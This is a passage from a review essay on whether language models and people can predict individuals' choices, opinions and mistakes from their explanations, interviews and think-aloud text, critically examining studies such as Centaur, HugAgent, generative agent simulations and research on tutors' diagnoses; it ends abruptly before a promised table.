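An observer given about 16 of a person's explanations predicted that person's other choices no better than an observer given everyone's explanations. One cause is that different people gave similar reasons, while the reasons varied greatly from problem to problem. Another may be that the method averages a person's reasons over all the problems, so it cannot represent someone who chooses the safe option when a sure sum is available and goes for the largest prize otherwise. A model that kept track of such conditions might make better predictions from the same explanations.

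Sorting people into four groups with similar reasons raised accuracy to 68.6%. However, the researchers seem to have formed the groups from all the explanations, including those for the choices they were predicting.

Reasons from other people on the same problem worked much better, but they are available only if others have already faced that problem. It is also doubtful that the words were responsible for the accuracy of the predictions. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same procedure without the explanations, counting every reason that agreed with the person's choice. Using the explanations was 3.5 points more accurate than that baseline when the researchers grouped reasons by person, but no more accurate when they grouped them by problem.

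The explanations did narrow down the reasons. The researchers calculated the effective number of reasons behind a prediction, which would be 47 if all counted equally and 1 if only one counted. It averaged 24.7 with the explanations and 40.3 without them, because two reasons that favour the same gamble cannot be told apart from choices alone. A shorter list that predicts equally well may be closer to how people decided. But the list would also be short if people tended to justify their choices afterwards with the same few conventional reasons.

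The study's preprint claimed that the reasons for each problem outperform prospect theory, but the published abstract calls them competitive with established models. The milder wording is more accurate, because the lead over prospect theory with its 1992 parameter values is 1.5 points and prospect theory, unlike the reasons, can be applied to a gamble that nobody has yet seen.

### Strategies for choosing between now and later

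Think-aloud text might also reveal a person's strategy without revealing their choice. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* covers choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as €40 today or €60 in two months. Someone can reach either choice by judging each option as a whole and then comparing the judgements, or by comparing the options one feature at a time, weighing the extra €20 against the two-month wait.

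In the first of two experiments, people thought aloud and chose freely. Three language models rated each transcript for how far the person was using one strategy or the other. The researchers also fitted mathematical models of the two strategies to each person's choices. The ratings differed between people in line with which mathematical model fitted their choices better. In the second experiment, the researchers told people how to decide, and the ratings reflected the resulting shift in strategy.

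The study decoded strategies but did not test whether the ratings help predict new choices. Its second experiment is valuable because the researchers told participants which strategy to use, and so had some independent knowledge of the process. Still, a person just told to "compare the amounts first" may repeat those words while thinking in some other way. The evidence would be stronger if the ratings could predict how the same person's choices change when, say, both delays grow by a month.

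### Programs written from one person's words and choices

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether a person's own words help an observer predict that person's choices. It used recordings of 72 people thinking aloud before 19 choices between gambles, apparently the same recordings as in the smaller 2024 experiment.

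For each person, a version of Llama wrote short programs that choose between two gambles. One program might multiply each prize by its probability and choose the gamble with the larger total. Another might take any sure gain and otherwise choose the gamble with the largest prize. Llama was given only some of the person's choices in one condition, and the think-aloud text as well in the other. The researchers scored each program on ten choices that Llama had not been given, then gave Llama the best program so far and asked it to write a better one.

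The finished program receives only the gambles, so it has to predict each choice and cannot read it off a transcript. On average, the programs written with think-aloud text did better. They had a lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on the ten choices for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%). The average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The count alone would not be convincing, since 72 tosses of a fair coin give at least 43 heads about 6% of the time. The think-aloud text seems to have helped a lot for some people and not at all for many others.

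Llama never saw the ten choices, but they still influenced the search because the programs' scores on them determined which program Llama would try to improve. The researchers also ran ten searches per person and kept the program with the best score. Selecting programs by score favors those that match choices by luck. A program that guesses at random has about a 5% chance of matching eight or more of ten choices, but the best of ten such programs has a 43% chance. The scores are therefore probably too good in both conditions.

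The think-aloud condition had the same number of searches, so this does not necessarily favour it. But it would if the transcripts led Llama to write more varied programs, because the best of a varied set tends to score further above the average. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test the final programs on choices not used in the search, which is difficult with only 19 choices per person.

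BIC normally penalizes each parameter, so a program with one fewer parameter could also score better while making identical predictions. Accuracy or held-out likelihood would show whether the predictions improved.

### Did the words reveal a different mechanism?

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues also sorted the programs into families by the structure of their calculations. The main ones were:

- Integrated utility, in which the program transforms and combines the prizes and probabilities within each option before comparing the options.
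- Explicit comparator, in which it calculates a value for each option and works with the difference.
- Rule-based operator, in which it applies conditional rules before combining the information into a choice.

For 69.4% of people, the best program written with think-aloud text belonged to a different family from the best one written without it. The researchers conclude that they can use the text to identify mechanisms that behaviour alone cannot reveal.

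But they did not report how often the family changes when the evidence stays the same. Llama writes different programs each time, so two sets of ten searches that both used only choices might also end in different families. If each set picked a family at random from three equally common ones, the two sets would disagree for 67% of people. If the families had shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the sets would disagree for 54%. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that the 69.4% is mostly chance.

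The changes had a direction, since 57% of the people whose program was an explicit comparator moved to integrated utility. This may be an effect of what each person said, or it may happen because integrated utility is the most common family whenever Llama reads think-aloud text, whoever is speaking. Giving Llama another person's transcripts would distinguish these explanations.

Some changes of family might not matter to behaviour at all. Let U(A) and U(B) be the values that a program gives to the two options. A standard formula turns them into the probability of choosing A, and it can be written in two ways:

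e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

A program that uses the left side works with each option's value separately, and one that uses the right side works with the difference between them. Both give the same probability for every pair of gambles, so they are behaviourally equivalent. The researchers say the changes they found go beyond superficial differences in code, and some clearly could, such as a change from a fixed rule to a weighted sum. But integrated utility and explicit comparator are defined similarly enough that one would want to check whether the programs ever predict different choices.

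The selection method also raises a problem for the claim that behaviour alone could not have revealed these mechanisms. In both conditions, the researchers selected programs by how well they fitted choices. The scoring could therefore favour a program inspired by the transcripts only if it fitted the choices better than its rival, in which case the choices alone could tell the two apart and the transcripts helped only by leading Llama to generate it. The experiment supports the view that think-aloud text is a useful source of hypotheses about a person, which is how Newell and Simon used it when they wrote rules for Subject 3.

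### Predicting choices without any words

An observer trained only on choices can also predict very well. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, each described in ordinary language. Without think-aloud transcripts, Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

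Binz and colleagues argue that psychology needs an integrated theory of the mind, because a specialised theory like prospect theory doesn't explain how people learn, plan or explore. They first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition but, as Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong*, toned down this claim when the paper was published in *Nature*. Orr and colleagues think that Centaur leads away from an integrated theory of the mind and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

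*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar objection and adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of a human mind. As a result, it behaves very implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that training Centaur on a huge collection of human decisions encourages it to reproduce human outputs, whether or not it arrives at them as people do.

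Another criticism is that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models seems to come from the history of a person's choices. Successive choices are related, so an observer may predict the next one well by noticing that someone has pressed the same key six times running. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports experiments that separated the task from the history of choices. With the history but no description of the task, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models. With the task but no history, it did worse than those models in some experiments. Anyone who uses Centaur's accuracy as evidence about how people solve a task should first subtract the accuracy that the history alone can achieve.

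Binz and colleagues' more modest claim is that Centaur has "tremendous potential for guiding the development of cognitive theories". This could be true even if Centaur itself explains nothing. If it correctly predicts choices that a theory gets wrong, those choices were not random, and the theory has missed something. The shortcut makes this less useful, because the theory may have missed only that people tend to repeat themselves. For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, Live Science asked Centaur's creators about a later critical study but had received no response by publication.

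### Reasoning that nobody reported

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to get explanations as well as predictions from choices alone. Their model, a small version of Qwen, reads a pair of gambles, writes some reasoning, and then estimates what percentage of people chose each option. In one problem, people could take $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% took the gamble.

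The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried out several answers and became more likely to produce the kind that earned a high reward:

reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

The reward included a small bonus for using the right format. An estimate of 61% for the gamble above would score 0.90. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning matched how anyone had actually reasoned, and the training data contained no reports of how people had decided.

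On 1,462 problems that the model had not seen, training reduced its typical error from about 26 percentage points to about 12. The researchers also trained the same model directly on the choices, without any reasoning, as Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur, and its error was again about 12 points. The trained model's predictions were therefore no more accurate with written reasoning than without it.

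The reasoning did affect the model's predictions. The untrained model's error fell to about 15 points when the researchers gave it the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model's error rose to 26 when they gave it the untrained model's reasoning. So the text contained most of what the model had learned about people's choices. This is evidence about how the model reaches its estimates, but people may make their choices differently. The 71% who took the gamble may not all have had the same reason, either.

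Zhu and colleagues ran a control in which they knew the true process behind the choices. They replaced the human data with choices by imaginary people who preferred gambles with fewer outcomes and cared about nothing else. For example, two-thirds of them would choose a gamble with one outcome over a gamble with two, whatever the prizes. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. Complexity also rose from about sixteenth to about sixth place among the ideas mentioned in its reasoning.

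This is evidence, as the researchers say, that the reasoning adapts to the data. They suspect that the model kept mentioning other ideas because its instructions were still about human choices. But the only thing that mattered to the imaginary people came sixth on the model's list, even though its predictions were nearly perfect. With real people, an observer couldn't tell from the predictions which of the listed ideas to ignore.

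For the human data, risk aversion and expected value appeared most often in the model's reasoning. Expected value is the average amount a gamble would pay if someone played it many times. Zhu and colleagues suggest that theorists should therefore pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. But expected value was one of the less common reasons in the explanations people wrote for Fuławka and colleagues. The two studies used different gambles, and Fuławka and colleagues acknowledge that people may find complex reasons hard to put into words. Expected value can also predict choices that nobody made by calculating it. Someone choosing between a 50% chance of €80 and a 50% chance of €60 will take the first, as the calculation predicts, just because 80 is more than 60.

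## Predicting what a particular person will answer on new questions

An observer may predict someone's answers well by knowing that person, or only by knowing what most people say. Fuławka and colleagues found that, for choices about gambles, a person's own explanations predicted their other choices no better than everyone's explanations did. Political and social opinions are more likely to show individual differences, because people openly disagree about them.

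### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used interviews to predict how particular people would answer questions. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding follow-up questions. To predict a person's answer, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole transcript of that person's interview and told it to imitate them.

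In their best-known result, the simulations predicted answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is the simulations' accuracy, 68.85%, divided by the rate at which people repeated their answers, 81.25%. Random guessing would score 33% on the same scale. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, about 14 points lower than those given the interview. Simulations given a short paragraph that people had written about themselves scored no higher than those given demographics.

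Park and colleagues later revised the study as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given only the interview, the model was 69.4% accurate, about ten points better than always giving the most common answer. With a random fifth of each transcript, it was 67.1% accurate, which is about three-quarters of that gain. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews worked almost as well as the full text, which suggests that the model relied more on the facts people mentioned than on how they spoke.

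For about four in ten answers, the interviews did not state the answer but gave the model some basis for inferring it. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. The model can soundly infer this about a particular person from knowing how students live, without any idea of how that person thinks.

Answers to other survey questions worked as well as the interviews, and combining the two added about three points. Other researchers have built simulations from survey answers alone. Toubia and colleagues (2025) created the Twin-2K-500 dataset for this purpose, collecting answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 people. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares simulations based on demographics with simulations based on survey answers, mainly for attitudes to retirement.

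### The person or the type

A simulation of a particular person might really be a simulation of an average person with a few details changed. Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, tested for this by comparing each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. Park and colleagues repeated the test with 200 of their participants:

| Information about the person | Agreement with the person | Agreement with the generic simulation |
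|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 61% | 75% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 64% |

Simulations based on demographics resembled the generic respondent more than the people they represented, while those based on interviews and survey answers resembled the people more. The demographic simulations fell 19 percentage points short of the 80% retest ceiling, and the richer information closed 12 of those points.

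Some stereotyping remained. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in the simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in those based on interviews and survey answers. When the model had information that someone was conservative, it seems to have predicted more conservative opinions than the person held.

The results were similar for personality, where the researchers predicted people's scores on five traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Simulations based on demographics were off by 0.65 on average, no better than assigning everyone the sample's average score. Interviews and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47, about halfway to 0.30, the amount by which people's own scores changed when they retook the test.

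The method failed on games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, every kind of simulation had an average error between 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. The model's choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, even when it had read a two-hour interview. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

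Training a model on the participants' own answers reduced the error in the games to 0.24. The trained model predicted better than any of the simulations, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. This can work because the median is the single guess that keeps the average error lowest.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They say that they designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it.

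### Opinions and changes of opinion

The interviews and the survey both covered many subjects, so the experiment could not show whether an observer can apply what it learns about a person on one topic to another. It also did not test whether an observer can predict how someone will respond to new information. Li and colleagues designed HugAgent to test both.

They recruited more than 120 people and kept 54. They dropped people who mostly questioned the task and people whose interviews were too short, repeated the same statements or contained fewer than five distinct ideas. Those who remained had explained their views at some length, which may make them easier to predict than most people.

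Participants completed questionnaires about zoning, healthcare and surveillance. They rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of reasons from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings for hypothetical situations, such as a rule that surveillance footage could be kept for only two days. Afterwards, a chatbot interviewed them, and they could type or speak their answers.

Li and colleagues call these think-aloud interviews, but the chatbot often asked questions such as whether crime rates raised or lowered the person's support, and how strongly. Ericsson and Simon would have objected that answering such questions requires people to theorize about causes. The transcripts are therefore closer to after-the-fact explanations than to what Subject 3 said while solving a puzzle.

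The benchmark has 356 items about current beliefs, such as whether a person thinks more reliable technology would raise or lower support for surveillance cameras. The answers come from parts of the interview the observer does not see. Another 1,386 items cover the person's ratings in the hypothetical situations, mostly ratings of the reasons rather than the overall level of support. The benchmark allows an error of two points on the ten-point scale and one point on the five-point scale.

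| Observer | Current beliefs | Ratings after new information | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 67.6% | 69.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% | 67.3 |
| Qwen-max | 77.4% | 58.9% | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.4% | 67.1% | 64.7 |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% | 0 |

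When predicting people's current beliefs, the best models closed about 60% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. When predicting ratings after new information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 38% of the gap, and Qwen-max was less than a point better than guessing the most common answer. The tolerance also makes these ratings look easier to predict than they are. When Li and colleagues required an exact match, no model was right more than 36% of the time.

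The models did much better than always guessing the most common answer at predicting whether and in which direction opinions moved. Their main weakness was predicting too little change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether a person's opinion had changed only 49% of the time, no better than chance. When an opinion did change and GPT-4o predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. The results don't include a baseline that predicts everyone will keep their earlier rating, so we cannot tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from staying close to that rating.

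The ceiling is also uncertain. Only 18 people took the retest, and the researchers excluded five whose demographic answers were inconsistent. This probably removed some careless respondents and made people look more consistent than all 18 would have. For the remaining 13, the 95% confidence interval for current beliefs is 80% to 90%, which overlaps with the models' intervals, so the models might already be close to the ceiling there. On ratings after new information, the gap is too large for the small sample to explain.

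The newest models in these results, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Newer models might not do better, since GPT-5.1 had a lower combined score than the older GPT-4o, though the difference is well within the margin of error. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen did about as well as Qwen-max.

### Another topic, another person

To find out what the models were using, Li and colleagues changed the interview that the model read. In one control, the model had the same person's interview on a different topic. In another, it had a different person's interview on the right topic. In a third, it had only the person's demographics. GPT-4o's accuracy was:

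| Information available to GPT-4o | Current beliefs | Ratings after new information |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same topic | 74.66% | 63.11% |
| Same person, different topic | 58.56% | 44.64% |
| Demographics only | 58.49% | 39.83% |
| Different person, same topic | 54.45% | 39.30% |

An interview on another topic gave the models almost no help in predicting a person's current beliefs, and was only about five points better than demographics for predicting their ratings after new information. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match a question to related remarks on the same topic rather than forming a consistent picture of the person that would apply to other topics.

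For example, one participant repeatedly brought up crime when asked about taller apartment buildings. An observer could tell whether crime rates affect this person's support just by matching the question to one of those remarks, without understanding that the person puts safety first. That understanding would also help predict their views on surveillance cameras.

However, the swap between people does not support this conclusion, because even an observer who understood someone perfectly would make worse predictions after reading somebody else's interview. Like Hong and Roth's swap of reasoning text, the swap instead tests how much of the gain is specific to the individual. A stranger's interview did not help GPT-4o, but it raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on current beliefs from 50.9% to 60.4%, compared with 77.2% for the right person's interview. More than a third of Qwen's gain from reading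 an interview may therefore have had nothing to do with the individual.

A stranger's interview can also mislead the model. If the person supports new apartments and the stranger opposes them, the interview is evidence for the wrong answer, so the model may be less accurate than it would be with no interview. A fairer substitute, modeled on Mayne and colleagues' control, would be an interview with a stranger who supports new apartments as strongly as the person does. If the person's own interview still led to better predictions, the model would have to be using more than the person's overall position.

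The swap between topics is better evidence for matching, but the result could also arise because someone's views on apartment buildings reveal little about their views on healthcare, in which case even an excellent observer would do badly. The retest ceiling cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it measures how consistently people answer the same question. A more relevant ceiling would be the accuracy of a statistical model trained on many people's answers about both topics, or of human readers who had studied the interviews.

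Li and colleagues found some evidence that a person's views on one topic carry over to another. The participant who worried about crime also wanted more cameras, and opposed redistribution in both housing and healthcare. The researchers report separate results for four people, and GPT-4o's predictions carried over between topics much better for some than for others. For one person, GPT-4o predicted the ratings they gave after receiving new information with 92% accuracy from an interview on the same topic, 84% from an interview on another topic and 39% from demographics. For another, the figures were 42%, 30% and 30%. So GPT-4o can sometimes use what a person says about one topic to predict their views on another. We can't tell from the average fall in accuracy how often it missed a connection and how often there was none.

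In all three controls, GPT-4o was also less accurate than it would have been if it had always predicted the most common answer. It evidently predicted poorly what these participants tended to think. Reading the right interview may have helped partly by correcting GPT-4o's mistakes about people in general. Examples of other participants' answers might have corrected those mistakes more easily.

### Why more of the interview barely helped

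Accuracy in predicting people's current beliefs rose from about 71% with five questions and answers to about 76% with the whole interview. Accuracy in predicting their ratings after new information started at 66% and stayed within one point of that, however much text the model was given. For 43% of the combinations of person and topic, the amount of text made no difference to accuracy.

The position of the useful remarks seems to matter more. In 23 people's interviews about surveillance, Li and colleagues kept the first seven questions and answers and replaced the rest with ones about the weather. The model did as well as before, or slightly better. When they removed the first seven and kept the rest, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that predicting a change of opinion depends on a few revealing remarks, and that later material can distract from them.

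This may be because the chatbot began by asking how far people supported the policy and why. The first answers would then contain the person's overall position and main reasons, and many later ones would repeat them. The interviews may also have lacked the information needed to predict a change of mind. People described what they currently thought, but an observer would need to know what had changed their minds in the past.

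### A student's next step

Predicting how someone will work through a problem might be different from predicting their opinions. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 think-aloud remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The students had to calculate how much of each substance a reaction uses or produces.

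GPT-4.1 had to continue a student's thinking with a single remark and predict whether the student would get the next step right. In one condition, it saw only the student's previous remark. In the other, it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and read like worked solutions. When a student had said only "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the whole problem. Its remarks also followed more closely from what came before than the students' did, especially when it had more context. The students jumped about, left thoughts unfinished and asked for hints. Borchers and colleagues suspect that the model had learned mostly from polished expert solutions, which leave out such hesitation.

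GPT-4.1 also predicted the students' success poorly. They got about 36% of the steps right, but it gave them an average chance of 69% with little context and 83% with more. It was bad at telling which steps would succeed. Given one step that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, it would assign the higher probability to the right one about 53% of the time with little context and 57% with more, compared with 50% for guessing.

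When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for a yes or no prediction, it was right 54% of the time with little context and 52.5% with more. Always predicting failure would have been right 64% of the time. The model's predictions were fairly consistent when repeated, so its errors were not mainly random.

GPT-4.1 may have judged the steps by how easy they were for itself, or taken a fluent remark as a sign that the student understood, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Borchers and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions short and tested each step in isolation, which gave the model little chance to learn about individual students. They tested only one other model, the much smaller WizardLM-2, which was also overconfident. BUGGY could predict a pupil's exact wrong answers because it started from many of that pupil's earlier answers. A comparable test for a language model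 would supply a student's remarks and results from several earlier problems, and use that student's past success rate as the baseline.

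## How well people predict other reasoners

GPT-4.1 predicted far higher success rates for chemistry students than they achieved. Human tutors similarly overestimate their pupils, although teachers are fairly good at judging which pupils are stronger.

### Judging pupils and predicting their mistakes

Researchers usually measure a teacher's accuracy by the correlation between the teacher's judgements of pupils and their test scores. The median correlation was 0.66 in a 1989 review by Hoge and Coladarci and 0.53 in a 2012 meta-analysis by Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller. If judgements and scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.53 means that a teacher comparing two random pupils will pick the one with the higher score about 68% of the time. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016) combined 33 studies of how teachers judge qualities such as intelligence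 and creativity, and found a lower average of 0.43. All these figures are approximate. Kaufmann pooled the earlier data on school achievement again in *Teachers' judgment accuracy* and found that the estimate depends on how researchers aggregate the results and whether they correct for publication bias.

A correlation also misses any error that affects the whole class equally. A teacher's predictions can correlate perfectly with pupils' scores even if every prediction is 20 points too high. A teacher can also know that a pupil is weak at subtraction without knowing that the pupil will answer 46 to 63 − 29.

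Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, tested whether tutors notice what a particular pupil has misunderstood. Eleven biology and nursing undergraduates taught 22 eighth-graders about the circulatory system. Twice in each session, the pupil drew the path that blood takes through the body, while the tutor drew the path they thought the pupil had in mind. Blood makes two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body, but some pupils think it makes only one.

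Equipment failures left usable data from 15 pairs. Tutors identified a pupil's model 82% of the time when it was correct but only 15% of the time when it was not, because they usually assumed that it was correct. Overall, they were right 53% of the time. These percentages imply that about 57% of the pupils' models were correct, so a tutor who always guessed "correct" would have been right slightly more often.

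The tutors noticed missing knowledge more often than false beliefs. Pupils lacked 46% of the 38 facts that the researchers looked for, and tutors recognized 63% of these gaps. But tutors noticed only 7% of the false beliefs that pupils revealed in their drawings and remarks.

Each tutor taught one pupil freely and then taught another using only neutral prompts that asked the pupil to explain more. In the free sessions, tutors noticed none of the false beliefs and always assumed the pupil had the correct model. With the prompts, they noticed 13% of the false beliefs and assumed a correct model 65% of the time. Pupils who explain more give a tutor more evidence, but every tutor used the prompts with their second pupil, so practice may also have helped.

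Professional experience helps tutors judge how much a pupil knows, but it seems to help them little in identifying the pupil's model. In a later experiment, 21 schoolteachers and 25 university students tutored people on the same subject. The teachers judged more accurately how many concepts a learner would know. Both groups were poor at identifying the learner's model, and by the end of the sessions all the tutors assumed the learner's model was correct. BUGGY did not have this problem, because it worked from the pupil's own wrong answers.

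### Working back from actions to goals

People tend to assume that the adults they watch are acting sensibly to get what they want. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how an observer could use this assumption to infer someone's goal.

Imagine watching a dot cross a room towards one of two goals, A or B. A wall with a gap in it stands in the way, so the dot can go around the wall or through the gap:

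| Route | Steps to A | Steps to B |
|---|---|---|
| Around the wall | 12 | 14 |
| Through the gap | 13 | 12 |

The observer begins by working out what the dot would do if it had each goal. Every step has a cost, so a dot heading for A should usually go around the wall and one heading for B should usually go through the gap. To allow for imperfect choices, the observer can use this formula:

P(route | goal) = e^(−β × steps by that route) / sum of e^(−β × steps) over both routes

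The number β represents how reliably the dot picks the shorter route. At β = 0 it chooses at random. At β = 1 it goes around the wall 73% of the time if its goal is A and 12% of the time if its goal is B.

The observer then sees the dot go around the wall and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | route) ∝ P(route | goal) × P(goal)

If both goals seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of A is now 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%.

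The observer predicts the next move by averaging over the possible goals. Suppose a dot past the wall turns upwards 95% of the time if it is heading for A and 10% of the time if it is heading for B. The chance that it turns upwards is then 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.10, or 83%.

These conclusions depend on how sensible the observer thinks the dot is. If the dot goes around the wall, the observer should consider A only 58% likely with β = 0.2, but more than 99% likely with β = 3.

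Baker and colleagues' full model applies this calculation to each step instead of each route. They showed 16 people 99 animations of this kind, paused each one partway, and asked how likely each of three goals was. When the wall was solid, people thought A and B about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap and the dot went around the wall anyway, people doubted B much earlier, as the model predicts.

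The researchers compared several versions of the model, which would explain differently why a woman stops in the street and runs back the way she came. She may be pursuing one goal erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand. The version that allowed changes of goal fitted people's ratings best. It also did better than a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards.

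This is good evidence about how people infer goals in simple mazes, but it does not measure how often people are right about each other. The researchers drew each path to lead to a particular goal, so it was reasonable to assume that the dot had one. An earlier version of the model, in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), also predicts what an agent will do when its surroundings change. For example, if someone closed the gap, a dot heading for B would have to go around.

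An observer can use timing in the same calculation. Suppose half of all close decisions take a person more than ten seconds, but only a tenth of easy ones do. If the person takes 15 seconds to choose between two job offers, the odds that the decision was close rise fivefold. But the observer needs to know how long this person usually takes, since a slow reader may take 15 seconds over an easy choice.

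### Do people expect too much rationality?

An observer who sets β too high will expect others to choose better than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* that people make this mistake about each other. In the paper's data on 9,831 choices between gambles, the options people preferred correlated at only 0.48 with the options that had the higher expected value.

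They contrast this with a 2017 experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in which people's inferences from others' choices were close to those of a rational model. Participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser preferred a particular item. For example, someone who gives up two sweets to take a third seems to like it a lot, while someone who accepts one electric shock instead of two others reveals much less. People's rankings correlated with those of the best rational models at 0.98 for sweets and 0.93 for shocks.

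These figures come from different tasks, so together they don't show that people overestimate each other's rationality. People may choose sensibly among sweets, which involve no probabilities, but badly among gambles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to predict others' choices between gambles.

More direct evidence comes from a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which compared people's choices with their predictions of other people's choices. When people avoided or sought risk, they expected others to do the same, but less strongly. Their predictions were closer than their own choices to what someone would choose by expected value alone. People may believe that others are more rational than themselves, but they could also make such predictions if they were unsure which way others would lean.

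Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language models of early 2024. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with expected value but at about 0.61 with what people chose. But it ranked the 47 choices of sweets almost exactly as people had, with a correlation of 0.97. Those models were better at interpreting choices as people do than at predicting them. Zhu and colleagues later halved a small model's prediction error by training it on human choices.

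### Guessing where a language model will fail

A person who can answer a difficult economics question can usually do simple arithmetic. People who expect the same of a language model may trust it with tasks it does badly.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the participants how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

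For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change it. BERT predicted that people were more likely to change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer (a 46% chance) than after seeing a right one (32%).

Some of the changes in people's confidence were badly mistaken. Llama 2, for example, correctly worked out how much of an increase in income people would spend but got a basic sum wrong. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not tell which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed someone or one who took away his son's games. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

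Because of this, a more capable model can even be less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the arithmetic model soon learn its limits and ask it only for arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of the other model see it solve hard calculus problems and trust it with all mathematics. If they ask equally often about the three subjects, it will be wrong a third of the time, even though it can answer everything the arithmetic model can.

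To look for this effect in real models, the researchers used BERT to estimate people's confidence in eight language models. They scored each estimate with this formula:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's confidence that it will be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. The researchers then rescaled the average so the best possible score was 1. With equal weights (α = 1), GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). With α = 99, which suits someone who will use a model only when at least 99% sure its answer is right, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca highest (0.392). The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

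These scores are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt answers that turn out to be wrong. The figures mean that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about a 61% chance. The researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions, which may be too few to establish such a small difference.

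The scores for equal weights may also depend more on how often each model was right than on how well people understood it. Someone who gave every answer a 61% chance of being right would score about 0.57 on a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.47 on one that is right 35% of the time. People seem to have had little idea which questions a model would get wrong, but they had seen only one of its answers, and regular users see many more.

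### Learning from examples and from explanations

With more examples, people can learn to predict a machine quite well. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a program that answers questions about pictures. Each of 280 people saw 100 pictures with the same question, such as "Is it raining?". Some predicted whether the program would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. In some conditions, people learned after each of the first 50 pictures what the program had done. The table gives their accuracy on the other 50:

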